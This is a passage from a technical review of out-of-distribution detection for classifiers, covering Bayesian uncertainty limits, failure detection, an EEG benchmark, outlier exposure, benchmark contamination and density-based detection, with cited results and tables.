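A model with one feature z and one weight w shows how the uncertainty shrinks. Let the difference between the two logits be wz, and suppose that w has a standard deviation of 1/√N after N training images. For an OOD input with z = 10, such as an aeroplane, the logit difference has a standard deviation of 1 after 100 images and 0.1 after 10,000. Training only on cats and dogs has therefore reduced the model's uncertainty about which of the two labels to give the aeroplane.

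Li and colleagues tested this on the last layer of a network. They took features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet-1K and fitted a linear layer to classify aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. They used a Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior over that layer's weights with a bell-shaped distribution centred on the best-fitting values. As they added training data, the posterior narrowed, and OOD detection worsened until it was close to that of an ordinary classifier with a single set of weights.

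### Does the limit argument apply to real networks?

The experiment is a favourable case for the argument because only a linear layer was uncertain and the features were fixed. *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Rosso, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) notes that epistemic uncertainty shrinks in proportion to 1/N when the data can identify a single best set of weights. This guarantee fails for networks with more weights than the data can determine. Two sets of weights may give the same predictions for every possible cat and dog image but different predictions for aeroplanes, and no number of cat and dog images will rule out either set.

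Even where the guarantee holds, smaller uncertainty doesn't necessarily make detection worse. Suppose an aeroplane has four times the epistemic uncertainty of a dog after 10,000 training images. If both uncertainties shrink in proportion to 1/N, the aeroplane's will still be about four times the dog's after a million. The ranking is unchanged, so the AUROC falls to 0.5 only at the limit, where every score is zero. The argument is stronger against detectors that use total uncertainty, because as the epistemic part shrinks, the aleatoric part dominates the total and the detector again mostly finds ambiguous inputs.

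Measurements support this picture for ID inputs. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) compares networks with the exact label probabilities of the process that produced their data. It reports that the error due to limited data fell roughly as a power law as the dataset grew, while the irreducible uncertainty stayed at about 0.10 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Rosso and colleagues found that uncertainty estimates from common Bayesian and ensemble methods followed similar trends on both ID and OOD inputs. They conclude that real datasets are typically too small to make epistemic uncertainty negligible.

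A more basic problem is that Bayesian inference does not guarantee high uncertainty away from the training data. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) gives an example with two hypotheses that make different predictions for every input. A finite training set can be enough to identify the right one, and epistemic uncertainty then disappears everywhere, including in regions the data never covered.

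Some other models do stay uncertain about inputs far from their training examples, as a detector's designer would want. A Gaussian process, for example, treats the outputs at different inputs as jointly normal, with correlations given by a kernel that the designer chooses. With the common RBF kernel, the correlation between the outputs at two inputs a distance d apart is e^(−d²/2l²), where l is a chosen length. At a distance of 3l the correlation is 0.011, so a single observation reduces the variance there by only about 0.01%.

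The difference lies in the prior, which encodes what the designer assumes before seeing data. D'Angelo and Henning studied very wide neural networks, for which exact Bayesian inference is possible, and found that common designs gave uncertainties that did not follow the distribution of the training inputs. Because the inference was already exact, better approximations to the posterior would not fix this. They also point out that a prior that helps a network generalise to new inputs makes it more certain about them, which conflicts with using uncertainty to detect them.

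Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) tested two approximate methods in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, ensembles of ten networks and Monte Carlo dropout. They trained the networks on different amounts of CIFAR-10 data and used house numbers as the OOD data. Detection worked well for large networks trained on plenty of data, contrary to a simple reading of the limit argument. But the AUROC fell below 0.5 for large networks with little data and for small networks with a lot. In the second case, epistemic uncertainty was low on ID images and even lower on OOD ones.

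Fellaji and Pennerath also found that epistemic uncertainty often fell as networks grew, although a network with more weights can fit the same data in more ways. How well these approximations detect OOD inputs therefore depends on the network and the amount of data, in ways the theory doesn't predict.

### Catching wrong predictions instead

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a safety monitor should reject the classifier's wrong predictions rather than look for OOD inputs. They define the classifier's scope as the set of inputs it labels correctly, and call finding inputs outside that set out-of-model-scope detection. Other researchers call it failure detection.

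Their definition avoids the question of when an altered image becomes OOD. In one of their examples, a CIFAR-10 classifier was right on 93.7% of the original images, and its accuracy fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and then 37.9% as they brightened the images in three steps. There is no obvious point at which the brightened images become OOD, but anyone with the correct labels can check which predictions are wrong.

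A perfect OOD detector would still let some wrong predictions through, because classifiers also make mistakes on ID inputs. Guérin and colleagues used the known source of each image to simulate such a detector in 54 combinations of networks and OOD datasets. When the OOD data came from new classes, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the errors. When the OOD data were altered images of known classes, it missed more errors and rejected many correct predictions.

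The share of errors an OOD detector misses depends strongly on how common OOD inputs are. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 6.3% of ID inputs and on every input from a new class. A perfect OOD detector catches 94% of the errors if half of all inputs come from new classes, but only 14% if 1% do, because the other 86% of errors are on ID inputs.

The best score for failure detection also differs from the best score for detecting new classes. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky built ImageNet-OOD to test detectors on new classes without other differences between the images, and used it to evaluate nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks. It contains 31,807 images from 637 classes, chosen by hand to be easy to tell apart from the known ones. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, measured how well similar scores predict errors on corrupted, restyled and unusually difficult images of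 known classes. The table gives AUROCs from both papers. In the last two columns, the AUROC is the chance that a correct prediction scores higher than a wrong one.

| Score | New classes (ImageNet-OOD) | New classes and ID errors (ImageNet-OOD) | Errors under covariate shift (Shin and Kim, one vision transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.798 | 0.869 | 0.854 |
| Maximum logit | 0.805 | 0.841 | 0.802 |
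| Energy score | 0.799 | 0.831 | 0.774 |
| ViM | 0.798 | 0.825 | 0.707 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.648 | 0.659 | 0.423 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.593 | 0.550 | 0.494 |

The maximum logit detects new classes slightly better than the maximum softmax probability, but it does clearly worse when the detector should also reject ID images that the classifier gets wrong. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky explain that the two scores rank new classes almost identically, but the maximum logit gives higher scores to the misclassified ID images. This helps only when the detector should accept every ID image.

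The feature-based scores in the last column vary a lot between networks. The Mahalanobis score has an AUROC of 0.423 on that vision transformer and 0.807 on ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network. The maximum softmax probability is more reliable, with an AUROC of 0.853 on ConvNeXt-B, though it also misses some errors. It reduces all the features to one number, so small changes in 767 of the vision transformer's 768 feature directions hardly affect it.

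Shin and Kim therefore add a second score, the distance from an input to correctly classified training examples of its predicted class, measured outside the main feature directions. Adding this score raised the AUROC by less than 0.001 on the vision transformer and from 0.832 to 0.841 on EfficientNet-B4, where the maximum softmax probability had been less accurate. The classifier's confidence apparently already contained most of the features' information about errors.

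Failure detection suits a user who cares only about the classifier's next answer, but not one who wants to find new kinds of object and collect data on them, a use that Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky also mention. If the cat-and-dog classifier can only guess on night-time photographs, about half its guesses will be right by luck. Under the failure-detection definition, the perfect monitor accepts those guesses, though no real monitor could pick them out. A cautious user would want to reject all the night-time photographs because they are unfamiliar.

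### The EEG benchmark

Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, tested both goals on the same data. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. One dataset, TUAB, had hospital recordings from more than 2,300 people, and neurologists had labelled the recordings as normal or abnormal. The other, CAUEEG, had recordings from 1,122 people with normal cognition, mild cognitive impairment or dementia. Bomatter and Gouk divided the recordings into two-second segments and made sure that no person's data appeared in both the training and test sets.

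For each dataset they trained a classifier with labels and a generative model without them. They altered the test segments in five ways that might occur by accident: changing the sampling rate, shuffling the electrode channels, changing the reference electrode, filtering out low frequencies, and filtering out high frequencies. Each alteration had three versions, usually of increasing severity, for 15 conditions in all. The detectors had to distinguish the altered segments from the originals, with no access to OOD data beforehand.

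The best detector, Signal in the Noise (SITN), runs the generative model backwards to turn a segment into noise and checks whether the noise looks as expected. The table compares it with three scores from the classifier on TUAB. The first five rows give the AUROC for one version of each alteration, and the last row gives the average over all 15 conditions.

| Alteration | Maximum softmax probability | Energy score | Mahalanobis | SITN |
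|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling rate doubled | 0.383 | 0.451 | 0.654 | 0.989 |
| All channels shuffled | 0.526 | 0.391 | 0.775 | 0.942 |
| Bipolar reference | 0.752 | 0.621 | 0.786 | 0.996 |
| Frequencies below 8 Hz reduced | 0.446 | 0.684 | 0.285 | 0.872 |
| Frequencies above 15 Hz reduced | 0.511 | 0.536 | 0.541 | 0.990 |
| Average of 15 conditions | 0.523 | 0.514 | 0.588 | 0.903 |

The logit-based scores were close to guessing on average, but not in every condition. On CAUEEG, the energy score had an AUROC of 0.230 when the reference was changed to a single central electrode. It ranked most altered segments as more ID than the originals, so the change did affect the logits, but in the opposite direction from the one expected for OOD inputs. The Mahalanobis score, computed from the same classifier's features, reached 0.925 in that condition. The features therefore contained information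 about the alteration that the classifier's confidence did not reflect. SITN also had a weak result, with an AUROC of only 0.604 for the mildest low-frequency filter on TUAB.

Confidence was still useful for predicting errors. On unaltered segments, the classifier was usually more accurate when its maximum softmax probability was higher, except at the very highest values, where accuracy fell. SITN was little help in predicting which unaltered segments the classifier would get wrong, apart from the most extreme 1%.

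Bomatter and Gouk then let the system reject segments instead of classifying them. They set SITN's threshold to reject about 1% of ID segments. For confidence, they converted the maximum softmax probability into an estimated chance that the predicted label was correct and rejected segments below 60%. The mixed data contained each TUAB test segment and a copy with its sampling rate doubled. Coverage is the share of segments that the system classified.

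| Rejection method | ID coverage | ID accuracy | Mixed coverage | Mixed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 80.5% | 100.0% | 67.5% |
| Confidence | 88.1% | 83.8% | 89.2% | 69.3% |
| SITN | 98.5% | 80.8% | 49.5% | 80.7% |
| SITN and confidence | 86.9% | 84.1% | 43.7% | 84.1% |

Half of the mixed segments were altered, so the share of altered segments each method accepted can be calculated from its coverage. Confidence accepted about 90% of the altered segments and 88% of the originals, even though the classifier was right on only about 55% of the altered ones. SITN accepted about 0.5% of the altered segments. On unaltered data, SITN improved accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, while confidence improved it by 3.3. Using both gave the best accuracy, because SITN removed altered segments and confidence removed difficult ones.

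The accuracies on mixed data were measured at different levels of coverage, because SITN rejected about half of the segments and the confidence threshold rejected about a tenth. A stricter confidence threshold would probably have raised accuracy further. The choice of the sampling-rate change also favoured SITN. Its AUROC there was 0.989, while the maximum softmax probability had its worst result of the 15 TUAB conditions.

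Bomatter and Gouk see their results as strong support for Li and colleagues' position. The results show that confidence can predict errors on familiar data yet fail to detect a change in the data. But every alteration was a covariate shift, so the benchmark doesn't test whether these scores can detect a new class, such as a disorder absent from training. Bomatter and Gouk also helped devise SITN, so independent researchers need to confirm its advantage.

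## When classifier-based detectors do work: pretraining, outlier examples and benchmarks

Classifier-based detectors did badly on most of the altered EEG recordings, but they do much better on many image benchmarks. When Zhang and colleagues compared detectors in 2023, the best post-hoc method for ImageNet-1K had an average AUROC of 0.957 on far OOD images. It used an ordinary ResNet-50, trained only on the thousand known classes, without retraining it.

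The earlier limit on AUROC implies that the total variation between the ID and OOD features averages at least 0.70 for this result. The network had therefore learned a good deal about how these images differ from its training data, although its training did not require this. So a classifier can detect some out-distributions, but it is harder to know in advance which ones.

### Detecting that familiar features are missing

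A classifier that only separates cats from dogs needs few features, but one that separates a thousand classes needs features that respond to fur, feathers, wheels, petals and much else. An unfamiliar object may activate only a few of the features that any one class depends on, so no class gets a large logit. The detector then flags the object because familiar features are absent, even if the network has no feature for what makes it new.

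Suppose each class has ten features, and each active feature adds 1 to the class's logit. A typical known object gets a maximum logit of 10. An unknown object that shares at most four features with any class gets a maximum logit of 4, and the detector flags it.

This explanation also predicts errors. A dog half hidden behind a tree is missing some of its features and may cause a false alarm. A photograph of a dog beside a strange machine keeps all the dog features, so the detector misses the machine. A new class that closely resembles a known one shares most of its features, so a classifier can confidently give it a known label. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (Lang, 2024) calls this mistake the "familiarity trap".

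Adding known classes gives the network more features, but also more classes that a new object could resemble. Zhang and colleagues used the same OOD images to test a network with 200 ImageNet classes and one with all 1,000. The largest softmax probability had a near-OOD AUROC of 0.833 with 200 classes and 0.760 with 1,000. The networks also differed in design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of classes, but it doesn't suggest that adding classes is enough to improve detection.

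### Combining features and logits

The detector with the AUROC of 0.957 is ASH, which removes many of the activations in a late layer, rescales the rest and computes a logit-based score from the result. A similar method, ReAct, caps unusually large activations and had an AUROC of 0.937 on the same images. Both are hybrids that use features and logits.

These detectors don't work as well with every classifier. On near OOD images for CIFAR-10, ASH had an AUROC of 0.753, while the largest softmax probability had 0.880. Even on ImageNet-1K, ASH's AUROC on near OOD images was 0.782, barely above the softmax baseline.

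Other hybrids add a feature-based score to a logit-based one, which helps if the two scores fail on different inputs. If two normally distributed scores each have an AUROC of 0.80 and their errors are independent, their sum has an AUROC of 0.88. If the scores always agree, adding them doesn't change the AUROC. If one of them is pure noise for a particular OOD dataset, adding it to the other with equal weight lowers the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.72.

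Li and colleagues tried such a sum with the Mahalanobis score and the largest softmax probability. The sum beat both scores on Textures for some networks, but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM, which adds the residual to the logits, was no more consistent. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-1K, ViM had a higher far-OOD AUROC than the baseline (0.927 versus 0.852) but a lower near-OOD AUROC (0.721 versus 0.760).

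Li and colleagues object that a hybrid inherits the weaknesses of both families, and it still can't distinguish OOD inputs from in-distribution inputs with identical features. But many OOD inputs have different features, and a hybrid can improve detection of these.

### Whether a more accurate classifier detects better

Open-set recognition is the task of classifying known classes while rejecting new ones. Vaze, Han and colleagues found in *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) that classifiers with higher accuracy on the known classes were better at rejecting new ones. On the standard small benchmarks, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.95. They then raised the accuracy of an ordinary classifier with longer training, more varied image alterations and softened labels, and used its maximum logit as the score. This detector beat the best specialised methods on four of six benchmarks.

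Across different network designs on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.88 for new classes that resemble the known ones and 0.63 for classes that don't. Among ResNets of different sizes, it was at least 0.99 for both.

Vaze and colleagues explain the trend through calibration. A classifier is calibrated if 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other confidence level. They expect more accurate classifiers to be better calibrated, which would make low confidence a more reliable warning. But calibration is an average over ID inputs. A perfectly calibrated cat-and-dog classifier can still be 99% confident that an aeroplane is a cat, so calibration explains improved detection of the classifier's own mistakes better than it explains improved detection of new classes.

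A larger study finds that the trend doesn't continue indefinitely. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 ImageNet classifiers, all ResNet-50s that differed only in how they had been trained. The eight OOD datasets ranged from near-OOD photographs to handwritten digits and synthetic images.

Detection improved with accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the standard ResNet-50 (rank correlation 0.38). Most of the networks below that level had been trained to resist adversarial attacks, which lowers accuracy. Above it, AUROC fell slightly as accuracy rose (correlation −0.08), a decline that Krumpl and colleagues report as statistically significant. A correlation this weak can be significant only if the test includes thousands of combinations of network, detector and dataset, and these are not independent. The result is better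 evidence that detection stops improving than that it gets worse.

The two studies are compatible if it matters how a classifier gains its accuracy. Vaze and colleagues' ResNets became more accurate as they got larger, while Krumpl and colleagues kept the size fixed and changed the training. Some of Krumpl and colleagues' most accurate networks were trained on blends of two images and their labels. This compressed the networks' features and narrowed the range of their maximum logits, so ID and OOD inputs overlapped more. Other changes to the training images can help. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, AugMix, which blends several altered copies of the same image, raised ASH's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K from 0.782 to 0.822.

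Krumpl and colleagues also checked whether detectors merely find images the classifier gets wrong. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the networks and groups of OOD data. The GRAM detector compares statistics from many layers of the network with their values on training images.

| Detector | Correct ID predictions against wrong ones | Correctly classified ID images against OOD | Misclassified ID images against OOD |
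|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 0.848 | 0.907 | 0.677 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.632 | 0.891 | 0.840 |
| GRAM | 0.500 | 0.897 | 0.897 |

The softmax score depends partly on whether the classifier is right, as expected from the argument about label uncertainty. GRAM's score is unrelated to correctness, yet it separates ID from OOD images about as well as the softmax score does on correctly classified images. A classifier can therefore contain useful evidence about whether an image is ID or OOD beyond its confidence, including in its earlier layers.

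The table also suggests that AUROC initially rises partly because more accurate classifiers misclassify fewer ID images. If a classifier's accuracy goes from 60% to 76% and the softmax AUROCs in the last two columns stay the same, its overall AUROC rises from 0.82 to 0.85. This can't be the whole explanation, since both of those AUROCs also rose and then levelled off or fell as accuracy increased.

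No detector was best for every network. The kind of OOD data accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC. The pairing of network and detector accounted for another 21%, more than either the network or the detector alone. SCALE, a detector that rescales activations much as ASH does, had the best average rank but lost much of its advantage on networks with more elaborate training. GRAM ranked second and was more stable.

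Even these rankings depend on the test data. On ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues found that GRAM did worse than the softmax baseline on both near OOD images (AUROC 0.617) and far OOD images (0.797). Zhang and colleagues didn't test on the digits and synthetic images that Krumpl and colleagues include in their averages. An engineer who has changed how a network trains therefore needs to compare detectors on that network rather than rely on a published ranking.

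### Pretraining and scale

Many practical classifiers start from a network pretrained on a much broader collection of images. Li and colleagues studied how this pretraining affects OOD detection in 54 networks of nine designs, using ImageNet-1K as the ID data and the largest softmax probability as the score. Among the less accurate networks, AUROC rose almost linearly with accuracy. Above about 75% accuracy, networks that classified equally well could differ considerably in how well they detected ImageNet-OOD images, depending on their pretraining data.

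The AUROC rose sharply for networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, but the ImageNet-OOD images come from ImageNet-21K, so these networks had already trained on the supposedly unknown classes. The vision transformer in Vaze and colleagues' study has the same problem. It departed from their trend after pretraining on classes that the test treated as new.

How much this matters depends on what the detector will encounter. If most OOD inputs will be everyday objects, a network that has already learned to recognise those objects has an advantage, and the benchmark score reflects it. But that score is a poor guide to how the detector will handle something absent from the pretraining data, such as a new type of vehicle.

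Li and colleagues also compared 12 networks of increasing size, up to the largest DINOv2 network, ViT-G/14. A detector using the largest softmax probability accepted 83.2% of ImageNet-OOD images as in-distribution with a ResNet-18 and 56.2% with ViT-G/14. On Textures, the figure fell from 71.0% to 48.0%.

The oracle probe improved too, though its error on ImageNet-OOD stayed above 5%. At every size, the best of six detectors that used no OOD data did worse than the probe. Using OOD data to choose the feature directions again closed much of the gap. Scale therefore reduces, but does not eliminate, both the information missing from the features and the difficulty of picking out the information that is there.

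Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection. This concession matters a lot in practice because their central premise is about classifiers trained only on the known classes, and an engineer can often avoid that condition by downloading a pretrained network. A probe error slightly above 5% would also leave an AUROC close to 0.95, which is good enough for some uses.

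They still argue that scale doesn't solve the problem in principle, because a pretrained network has no training signal that connects its features or logits to whether an input is ID. Broad pretraining also doesn't guarantee that the features include the distinction a user needs. For example, the frozen DINOv2 network had difficulty with new classes in narrow domains.

### Training with outlier examples

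Outlier exposure provides a more direct training signal. The designer collects images from outside the known classes and trains the classifier to be uncertain about them. If O is the distribution of these training outliers and p_k(x) is the classifier's probability for class k, the loss is

L = E_P[−log p_y(x)] + α E_O[−(1/K) Σ_k log p_k(x)].

The first term is the usual classification loss on ID images. The second, weighted by the constant α, is smallest when each of the K classes has a probability of 1/K. Another method adds a class, often called "unseen" or "background", and trains the classifier to assign the outliers to it. The cat-and-dog classifier would then have an output for "neither".

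Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out what these methods learn if training succeeds perfectly. Let o(x) be the density of the training outliers, and define

w(x) = p(x) / [p(x) + α o(x)].

This is the probability that x is ID rather than a training outlier, if the outliers are α times as common as ID images. It falls as o(x)/p(x) rises, so it ranks inputs by the likelihood ratio, with the training outliers in place of the unknown Q.

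At a given x, the outlier-exposure loss is

−Σ_k [p(x) p(k | x) + α o(x)/K] log p_k(x).

The loss is smallest when the classifier's probabilities are proportional to the terms in square brackets. Dividing by their total gives

p_k(x) = w(x) p(k | x) + [1 − w(x)]/K.

The classifier's prediction is thus a mixture of the correct label probabilities and a uniform distribution. If m(x) is the largest correct label probability, the largest softmax probability is w m + (1 − w)/K. With an extra class and the same weighting, each known class k has probability w p(k | x) and the extra class has probability 1 − w. A detector can then use either w or the product w m. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that a third method, which trains the energy score to differ between ID images and outliers, also ranks inputs by w.

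The formulas give different results for ambiguous images. In the next table, the image of a dog and the image of both a cat and a dog are each nine times as likely to be ID as to be a training outlier, and the image of an aeroplane is nine times as likely to be a training outlier as to be ID.

| Image | w | m | Outlier exposure | Extra class, w | Extra class, w m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dog | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
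| A cat and a dog together | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| An aeroplane | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Even with perfect training, outlier exposure ranks the aeroplane as more ID than the ambiguous photograph. With only two classes, an ambiguous image has the lowest possible score, so label uncertainty remains a problem. Both scores from the extra class put the aeroplane last. With a thousand classes, 1/K is negligible and outlier exposure gives almost the same ranking as w m.

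Bitterwolf and colleagues tested these methods with OpenImages, a large and varied collection of photographs, as the outliers. The table gives the FPR@95 for some of the test sets, none of which were used in training.

| Method | CIFAR-10 against house numbers | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 against house numbers | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 47.9% | 60.4% | 75.5% | 80.6% |
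| Outlier exposure | 9.6% | 54.1% | 47.4% | 84.6% |
| Extra class, w | 2.4% | 72.0% | 11.6% | 93.9% |
| Extra class, w m | 7.5% | 55.2% | 37.1% | 84.5% |

Training with OpenImages outliers greatly improved the detection of house numbers, although OpenImages is not a house-number dataset, but did little or nothing for near OOD data. The score w, which depends most on the training outliers, was the best on house numbers and the worst on near OOD data, where it was close to guessing for the CIFAR-100 classifier. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same larger collection of tiny images, so a network that learns how OpenImages photographs differ from one may treat the other as ID.

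The average FPR@95 over five combinations of ID data and training outliers was 60.8% for the ordinary classifier and between 18.4% and 19.6% for the main methods trained with outliers. The similar results across these methods fit the theory that they estimate closely related quantities. Bitterwolf and colleagues also report that outlier exposure cut the average FPR@95 from 36.7% to 4.3% when a restricted set of ImageNet classes served as ID data and the remaining classes as outliers.

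Part of the benefit comes from better features. In one experiment, a network learned to classify CIFAR-10 images and, through a separate output, to separate ID images from outliers. The classification loss was the usual one and did not use the outliers. Even so, the FPR@95 of the classifier's largest softmax probability fell from 53.0% to 29.3%, because the two tasks shared the same features. But on CIFAR-100, the same change made almost no difference.

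Zhang and colleagues' results show how much the choice of outliers matters. For their CIFAR classifiers, they used images from 597 ImageNet classes, none of which appeared in the test sets. One of their two near-OOD datasets, Tiny ImageNet, also consists of ImageNet photographs. Outlier exposure with these images raised the near-OOD AUROC from 0.880 to 0.948 for CIFAR-10 and from 0.803 to 0.883 for CIFAR-100. For the 200-class ImageNet network, with the other 800 classes as outliers, it raised the near-OOD AUROC by only 0.015 and lowered the far-OOD AUROC from 0.901 to 0.890.

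### The costs and limits of outlier examples

Outlier exposure can also make a classifier worse at its main task. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the same 597 classes as outliers. It detected most kinds of OOD images better than an ordinary classifier, though not handwritten digits. But its accuracy was over 10% lower on covariate-shifted images of the known classes.

Perfect training would not have this effect, because mixing the correct label probabilities with equal ones leaves the most probable class unchanged unless w is zero. In a real network, though, a blurred image of a dog may look more like the outliers than like the training images of dogs. The loss then pushes the label probabilities for that image close together, so a small error can put the wrong class first.

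The choice of data may have made the loss larger. Two of the three test sets, STL-10 and CINIC-10, consist largely or entirely of ImageNet photographs, as do the outliers. The network may have learned to give low-confidence predictions for anything that looks like a shrunken ImageNet photograph. This wouldn't explain errors on the third test set, which contains corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

Li and colleagues say that outlier exposure also significantly reduced accuracy on ordinary ID images. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only slightly, from 95.1% to 94.6%. A user whose inputs rarely change might accept that loss, but one who needs the classifier to work in fog or with a different camera would have more reason to worry.

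Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to recognise keyboards, porcupines and an extra class for everything else, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. They then tested it on the other CIFAR-100 classes. It correctly placed bottles and cans in the extra class, since they resemble cups, but often failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

The experiment used only two kinds of outlier, so it shows that resemblance matters but not how well a broad collection would work. Bitterwolf and colleagues' results with OpenImages suggest that a broad collection can cover many far OOD inputs and still miss near ones. Li and colleagues call an extra class the most natural repair for a supervised classifier, but they object that its examples must represent what the detector will meet, and that in a setting such as autonomous driving, each surprise may be different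 from the last.

Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend w m as the safest choice when the designer doesn't know which out-of-distribution inputs to expect. If the training outliers are unrepresentative, the classifier's confidence still contributes to the score. However, the detector again depends partly on label uncertainty.

### What a high benchmark score shows

A high AUROC shows that a detector can separate two particular collections of images, but the difference it uses may have nothing to do with new classes. Zhang and colleagues excluded two popular OOD datasets because resizing had left visible artefacts that made detection trivial. A detector that responds to such artefacts can score well and still miss a new object photographed with the usual camera.

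Benchmarks also use OOD data to choose the settings of many detectors. Zhang and colleagues chose the settings of post-hoc methods on a separate set of OOD images, which is fairer than using the test images. For ImageNet-1K, however, these images came from the same collection as one of the three far OOD test sets. A user without comparable images would have to choose the settings some other way.

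Some OOD test sets include images from the classes the classifier was trained on. Balachandran cites an earlier audit which found that in some widely used OOD datasets for ImageNet, more than half of the images showed objects from these known classes. The auditors built a replacement, NINCO, by checking images by hand. Zhang and colleagues use its 5,879 images as one of their near OOD datasets. They also removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet that overlapped with the CIFAR classes.

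Such contamination usually makes a good detector look worse. Suppose a share c of the supposed OOD images are really ID and score like other ID images. If the AUROC on the genuine OOD images is A, the measured AUROC is

(1 − c) A + c/2.

With c = 0.5, even a perfect detector has an AUROC of only 0.75 and an FPR@95 of 47.5%.

Contamination can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one detector recognises new objects with an AUROC of 0.90, while another responds only to a difference in photographic style and has an AUROC of 0.80 whether the test images show new or known objects. With c = 0.5, the first detector's measured AUROC falls to 0.70, while the second's stays at 0.80. The second detector ranks higher because it also flags images of known objects, which the benchmark counts as correct.

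Overlap between training outliers and test data, by contrast, makes detectors look better. In the first version of OpenOOD, some classes appeared in both the training outliers and the OOD test sets. Methods that trained on the outliers were partly solving an ordinary classification problem, with labelled examples of both in-distribution and OOD data. Zhang and colleagues separated the classes in the later version.

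Balachandran's AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents came from a different mistake. Memos served as the unknown class, but they were in both the classifier's training data and the detector's ID reference data, so the detector correctly ranked them as familiar. Retraining the classifier without memos gave the earlier figure of 0.911. Keeping the original classifier and replacing memos with advertisements, which were not in its training data, gave 0.936.

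The oracle probe helped reveal the mistake. It separated memos from the other documents perfectly while the classifier was still training on memos, and had an AUROC of 0.985 after they were removed. Balachandran therefore proposes a warning sign for this kind of leak: a nearly perfect oracle combined with an AUROC below 0.65 for every detector fitted to ID data alone. In a controlled test, this combination appeared in 18 of 20 deliberately leaked settings and one of 32 clean ones.

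Balachandran then checked 24 standard pairs of ID and OOD data across four networks. Only one pair, CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, showed the warning sign, and Balachandran attributes this to the pair's difficulty rather than to a leak. So the mistake with the memos doesn't seem to explain the generally poor results on near OOD benchmarks.

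## Detection as density estimation

Classifier-based detectors work only if a network trained for another task has also learned information that distinguishes out-of-distribution inputs. Density estimation avoids this dependence by modelling the inputs themselves. The designer fits a model to the training images, uses it to compute the density p(x) of each new image, and flags the image as out-of-distribution if p(x) is below a threshold.

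Density estimation needs no labels. A classifier of cats and dogs can ignore fur, but a density model must account for it to describe the images well. The model should then give an aeroplane a low density, even if its pointed wingtips resemble a cat's ears. Maximum likelihood, the usual training method, raises the density of the training images. Since the total probability is fixed at one, the density elsewhere has to be lower.

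### The out-distribution behind a density threshold

By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the best detector flags x when q(x)/p(x) exceeds a constant k. If Q is uniform, q(x) is a constant c wherever inputs can occur, so the rule becomes

p(x) < c/k.

A density threshold is therefore the best possible detector for a uniform out-distribution. It is also best for some others, such as a wider bell curve with the same centre as P. In general, it is best when the likelihood ratio rises as p(x) falls.

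Few users need to detect uniform noise, and spreading Q evenly over more meaningful categories may not help. In an example from Li and colleagues, the training images show a thousand breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat, with as many dogs as cats. Each dog breed is then a hundred times rarer than each cat breed, so a model precise enough to represent breeds will typically rate a dog as a hundred times more OOD than a cat. This ranking is right if OOD images are spread evenly over the breeds, but it doesn't help a user who wants to detect aeroplanes.

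### A change of coordinates can reverse the ranking

The Q for which a density threshold is best depends on the coordinates, because uniformity does. Let x again be the brightness of an image, from 0 to 1, but suppose the training source now favours bright images, with p(x) = 2x. The table shows how the density changes if the software stores x² or x⁴ instead of x.

| Stored value | Density at brightness 0.1 | Density at brightness 0.9 | Q for which a density threshold is best |
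|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.2 | 1.8 | q(x) = 1 |
| x² | 1 | 1 | q(x) = 2x |
| x⁴ | 50 | 0.62 | q(x) = 4x³ |

Storing x⁴ instead of x divides the density by 4x³, which turns 2x into 1/(2x²). The dark image, which had a ninth of the bright image's density, now has 81 times the bright image's density. Storing x² gives every image the same density, so a threshold can't separate any two images. The corresponding Q is the training distribution.

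*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) proves that a change of coordinates can always reverse which points have higher density, if the density is positive throughout a convex region. For almost any continuous positive score, some invertible change of coordinates makes each point's density equal to its score. In two or more dimensions, another change of coordinates swaps the densities of two chosen points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. So even if the data follow a standard normal distribution in the new coordinates, this doesn't determine which points are unusual.

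They also give an example with pixel colours. Nearly all the pixels are shades of black, spread evenly over a cube of colours with sides of 10 units. About one in a thousand is white, from a cube with sides of 1 unit, and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey, from another cube of that size. Black and white have the same density, about 0.001, because black pixels are about a thousand times as common but are spread over a thousand times the volume. A density threshold would therefore flag only the dark grey pixels, although a person would pick out the white ones.

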